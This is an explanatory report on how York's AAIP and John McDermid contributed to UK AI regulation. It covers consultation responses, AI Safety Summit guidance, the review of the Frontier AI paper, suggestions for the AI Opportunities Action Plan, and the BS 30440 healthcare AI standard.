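Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records the Lords debate on the report that November. Stowell was pleased that the government had adopted some of the committee's suggestions for a register of AI risks. She still wanted mandatory tests, but only for the largest and riskiest models, and she asked the new government whether regulators were getting the support they needed. Her opening speech did not mention the liability review.

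## What did York tell government departments and regulators about AI safety?

AAIP answered the government's 2023 consultation on regulating AI, but its answer does not appear to be public. York otherwise advised departments on AI mostly through published guidance and commentary, in which it asked for safety cases, better-equipped regulators and more use of existing safety engineers. McDermid also commented on a government paper about frontier AI before its release. There is no public sign that York answered a regulator's consultation, although a draft British standard for AI in healthcare cited its research.

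### The 2023 white paper

In March 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) proposed that existing regulators should each apply five shared principles, including safety and fairness, to AI in their own industries. It asked the public 33 questions, including whether the principles covered the risks and whether regulators should have a legal duty to consider the principles.

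DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) lists AAIP among 207 respondents. This is the fourth confirmed submission, after the two responses to the Law Commissions and McDermid's appearance in the Lords, and the only one the public can't read. DSIT named only those who used its online form, so other York researchers may have responded by email without being listed.

DSIT analysed 359 written submissions and summarised the arguments without naming who made them. One respondent objected that a rule on disclosing the use of AI assumed that a single company could see the whole supply chain. A York engineer might well have made that objection, but the summary doesn't show who did.

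Over half of those who answered wanted the legal duty. A majority thought the principles would cover the risks if regulators applied them effectively, while those who disagreed tended to worry about enforcement and whether regulators were ready. DSIT kept its approach, announced £10 million to improve regulators' AI skills, and said it would legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do".

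Some of York's thinking did reach DSIT through another response, *Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI)*, from the National Engineering Policy Centre, which represents 43 engineering organisations. The centre recommended safety cases for AI and said AAIP's guidance on them was "already influencing standards and regulation", but the only evidence it gave for that influence was two links to AAIP's own websites.

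The centre also passed on the view of an unnamed Fellow of the Royal Academy of Engineering, who had talked to many regulators, "especially the HSE" (the Health and Safety Executive), and found that they needed clearer guidance. This may have been McDermid, who is a Fellow and joined the HSE's board in 2019, but other Fellows could fit the description.

The response in the TAS Hub's *AI regulation* is easier to misattribute. It has 14 authors at six universities. Only Beverley Townsend, of the separate Resilience Node, is at York, and nothing in the response indicates who wrote which part.

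Several points in the Hub's response resemble McDermid's. The Hub wanted continuous monitoring of AI, and reported that regulators at a workshop in May 2023 had complained of too few technical staff. It also proposed a central scheme for reporting problems with AI, like the Yellow Card scheme for the side effects of medicines. The Hub's response should be counted separately from AAIP's evidence, even if a York name appears beside these ideas, because AAIP sent DSIT its own response. The two programmes did share people and money, since projects involving AAIP researchers won almost £300,000 from the TAS programme in 2022.

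### Guidance for the AI Safety Summit

AAIP published its guidance for policymakers on 19 October 2023, about two weeks before the government's AI Safety Summit. The guidance was not a response to a consultation. The University of York summarised it under the headings of evidence, community and skills.

AAIP wanted policymakers to call for AI safety cases. It expected these to increase public trust in AI and give companies a clear path to putting their systems into use. The benefit to companies seems more certain, because a company that knows it will have to show how its software performs on children can collect the data during development. Public trust is harder to win, because people outside the company have to be able to see the safety case or rely on someone who has seen it. The National Engineering Policy Centre had pointed out that companies would be reluctant to publish details that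 might help their competitors. One participant at its roundtable thought public bodies should take the lead.

AAIP used "community" to mean the UK's existing safety experts. It argued that the country's long record in safety meant it could build safety into AI from the start and consider the whole system, not only the model. At roundtables on the white paper, regulators had similarly suggested to DSIT that they would have to work with safety engineers and AI experts on ways of checking AI.

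The advice on skills was to train people in industry, regulation and government, at different levels of knowledge and seniority, so that they could "ask the right questions at the right time". AAIP ran such courses, so it stood to gain if the government paid for more training. The National Engineering Policy Centre understood that AAIP had already taught staff from the regulators of medicines, shipping and vehicles. That experience gave AAIP a good idea of what regulators didn't know.

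AAIP research fellow Zoe Porter (2023) questioned the priorities of the wider debate in *Reflections on AI Governance in 2023*, published on 8 November, the day McDermid spoke to the Lords committee. Porter accepted that criminals might misuse AI and that asking whether advanced systems could escape human control filled a gap, but thought more ordinary failures were urgent too.

The example was a doctor who has the final say over an AI system's recommendation. The doctor can easily reject a recommendation that is obviously wrong, but early evidence suggested that in a borderline case, accepting the system's advice helps shield the doctor from liability, even if the advice is unusual. A doctor who is formally in control may therefore have a good reason to defer to the system, and requiring a human to make the decision does not remove that reason.

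### The review of the frontier AI paper

On 25 October 2023, the UK government published *Frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper for the summit. McDermid was one of eight outside experts who reviewed it. The others included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Irene Solaiman, who appeared with McDermid in the Lords two weeks later.

The government thanked the panel for its "insightful comments and feedback". It wrote that the experts "only provided comments for consideration" and that the paper did not represent their views. The paper was not government policy either, according to the UK government (2023).

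Neither the comments nor the earlier drafts appear to be public, so there is no way to tell what McDermid wanted to change or whether officials agreed. The paper seems to have mattered, since Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State, later wrote that it and other government research had "laid the groundwork" for an international agreement on evaluating the science of AI safety. The Lloyd's Register Foundation is right that McDermid reviewed an important paper, but that is weak evidence that he influenced it.

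### Six changes to the AI Opportunities Action Plan

In January 2025 a new government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, with 50 recommendations for using AI to improve public services and the economy. McDermid called it "a great start" and suggested six improvements. A year later, DSIT said in a progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), that it had met 38 of the 50 commitments.

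| Subject | What McDermid suggested | What DSIT reported in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Growth Zones (areas for new data centres) | Spread them around the country and consider small nuclear reactors for power | Five zones in England, Wales and Scotland, with new small reactors in North Wales |
| Data | Agree international data sharing and help companies within an industry to share data | Over £100 million for a National Data Library, but no mention of international agreements |
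| Skills | Train people across disciplines and make it cheaper for overseas students and staff to come | Over 1 million free AI courses, new scholarships, wider visa routes and refunds of some visa fees |
| Regulators | Give them more expertise and money, and develop common approaches | Two funds worth £12.5 million in total, and annual reports from regulators on AI |
| Assurance | Fund methods and tools for several years, and have at least one Growth Zone focus on them | An £11 million fund due to open in spring 2026 and a new measurement centre |
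| AI in government | Involve regulators in pilots of critical systems to speed up approval | Plans for a sandbox, a supervised trial in which some rules can change |

McDermid proposed York Central, a brownfield site in York, for a Growth Zone. The infographic for DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) lists the five locations as Oxfordshire, South Wales, North Wales, the North East and Lanarkshire.

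The government still appears to spend little on regulators compared with frontier AI. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests the most powerful models, received £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review. That is about 19 times the £12.5 million in the two funds for regulators, although the sums may cover different periods. McDermid argued that most regulators have to deal with more conventional AI, in robots, vehicles and medical devices, and need experts in those systems. He had also told the Lords that regulators would struggle to get the skills they needed.

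On assurance, he wanted companies to "design for safety" and criticised "build-test-improve". To give an invented example, a company might build a warehouse robot, find in testing that it doesn't notice crouching people, and retrain the software. A safety engineer would have asked at the start who might be on the floor and why, and might have chosen a different sensor.

McDermid said tools for this kind of work are hard to produce and have to evolve with the technology, so short projects won't deliver them. DSIT's fund is meant to help create a market for assurance services, which McDermid expected to be profitable. That market could be useful, but companies can buy an independent test at the end of development without changing how they design their systems.

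McDermid suggested a "pilot clearance" for AI in government. Regulators would take part in the trial of a critical system, so that they already knew it well when it came up for formal approval. He wanted this to speed up the existing approval process. The sandbox in DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025) would instead oversee products that current regulation hinders and modify particular rules for them under safeguards, so it could change what the approval process requires.

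The Growth Lab was still a proposal in January 2026, when DSIT's call for evidence on it closed. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *AI report card update* (2026) calculated that the government had met only half of the plan's recommendations on regulation and gave the sandbox as an example of unfinished work.

None of this shows that ministers followed McDermid's advice. The plan already included Growth Zones, support for regulators and work on assurance when he commented on it, so progress in those areas may only mean that the government was carrying out its own plan. Progress on the ideas he added would be better evidence, but DSIT reported no international data agreements, no Growth Zone for assurance and no pilot clearance.

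### Regulators

The news archive of York's partnership with Lloyd's Register Foundation covers 2018 to May 2025 and contains no announcement of a response to a consultation by the regulators of medicines, aviation, shipping, workplace safety or data protection. There is also no public sign that York answered the call for evidence in *Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, which the medicines regulator, the MHRA, closed in February 2026. The MHRA asked how to check AI medical devices once they are in use and who should be liable for them. York researchers have studied both questions.

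York also worked with officials more directly. McDermid named seven public bodies that CfAA had worked with, including the HSE, the MHRA and the Maritime and Coastguard Agency. In 2024 he joined the Department for Transport's College of Experts. York also says that he and Jack Stilgoe of University College London shaped the recommendations in a 2022 report on self-driving vehicles by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body. A board member or adviser can probably influence a regulator more than someone who responds to a consultation, but much less of that advice is published.

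### The healthcare AI standard

York's clearest contribution to one industry's rules went through the British Standards Institution (BSI), the national standards body. A hospital can refuse to buy products that don't meet a British standard, even though the standard isn't a law. In September 2022, BSI released a draft of *BS 30440 Validation framework for the use of AI within healthcare* and asked for comments.

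The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *New draft BSI standard features AAIP research* (2022) identifies two York contributions to the draft. One was a reference to AMLAS, AAIP's method for building a safety case for software that uses machine learning. The other was a link to a paper on how people work with healthcare AI, which came out of an AAIP project and was published by the Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors. The Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Sculpting complex safety data* describes the same two contributions but says the consultation closed in December 2023. That year must be wrong, because BSI had withdrawn the draft in July 2023. The final version is BSI's *Validation framework for the use of artificial intelligence (AI) within healthcare* (2023).

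Sujan, Smith-Frazer and colleagues (2023) explain in *Validation framework for the use of AI in healthcare* that the standard has 18 criteria covering a product's life from the first idea to monitoring in use. The developer has to document evidence for each criterion, and an outside auditor checks it. This is close to what York recommends, but the standard also drew on an extensive review of other guidance, a panel of experts and two public consultations. Mark Sujan, the paper's lead author, had AAIP funding but didn't work at York. The paper doesn't cite AMLAS, so it can't show how much the final standard drew on York's method.

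Sujan and colleagues also acknowledge a gap in the standard, which assumes that a supplier knows how its product was designed or can find out from the developer. A company that builds a hospital tool on somebody else's language model may not have this information or be able to get it, and would then fail the audit unless it could design extra safeguards around the model. The duty to collaborate that McDermid proposed to the Lords might help if it made the model's developer hand over the information.
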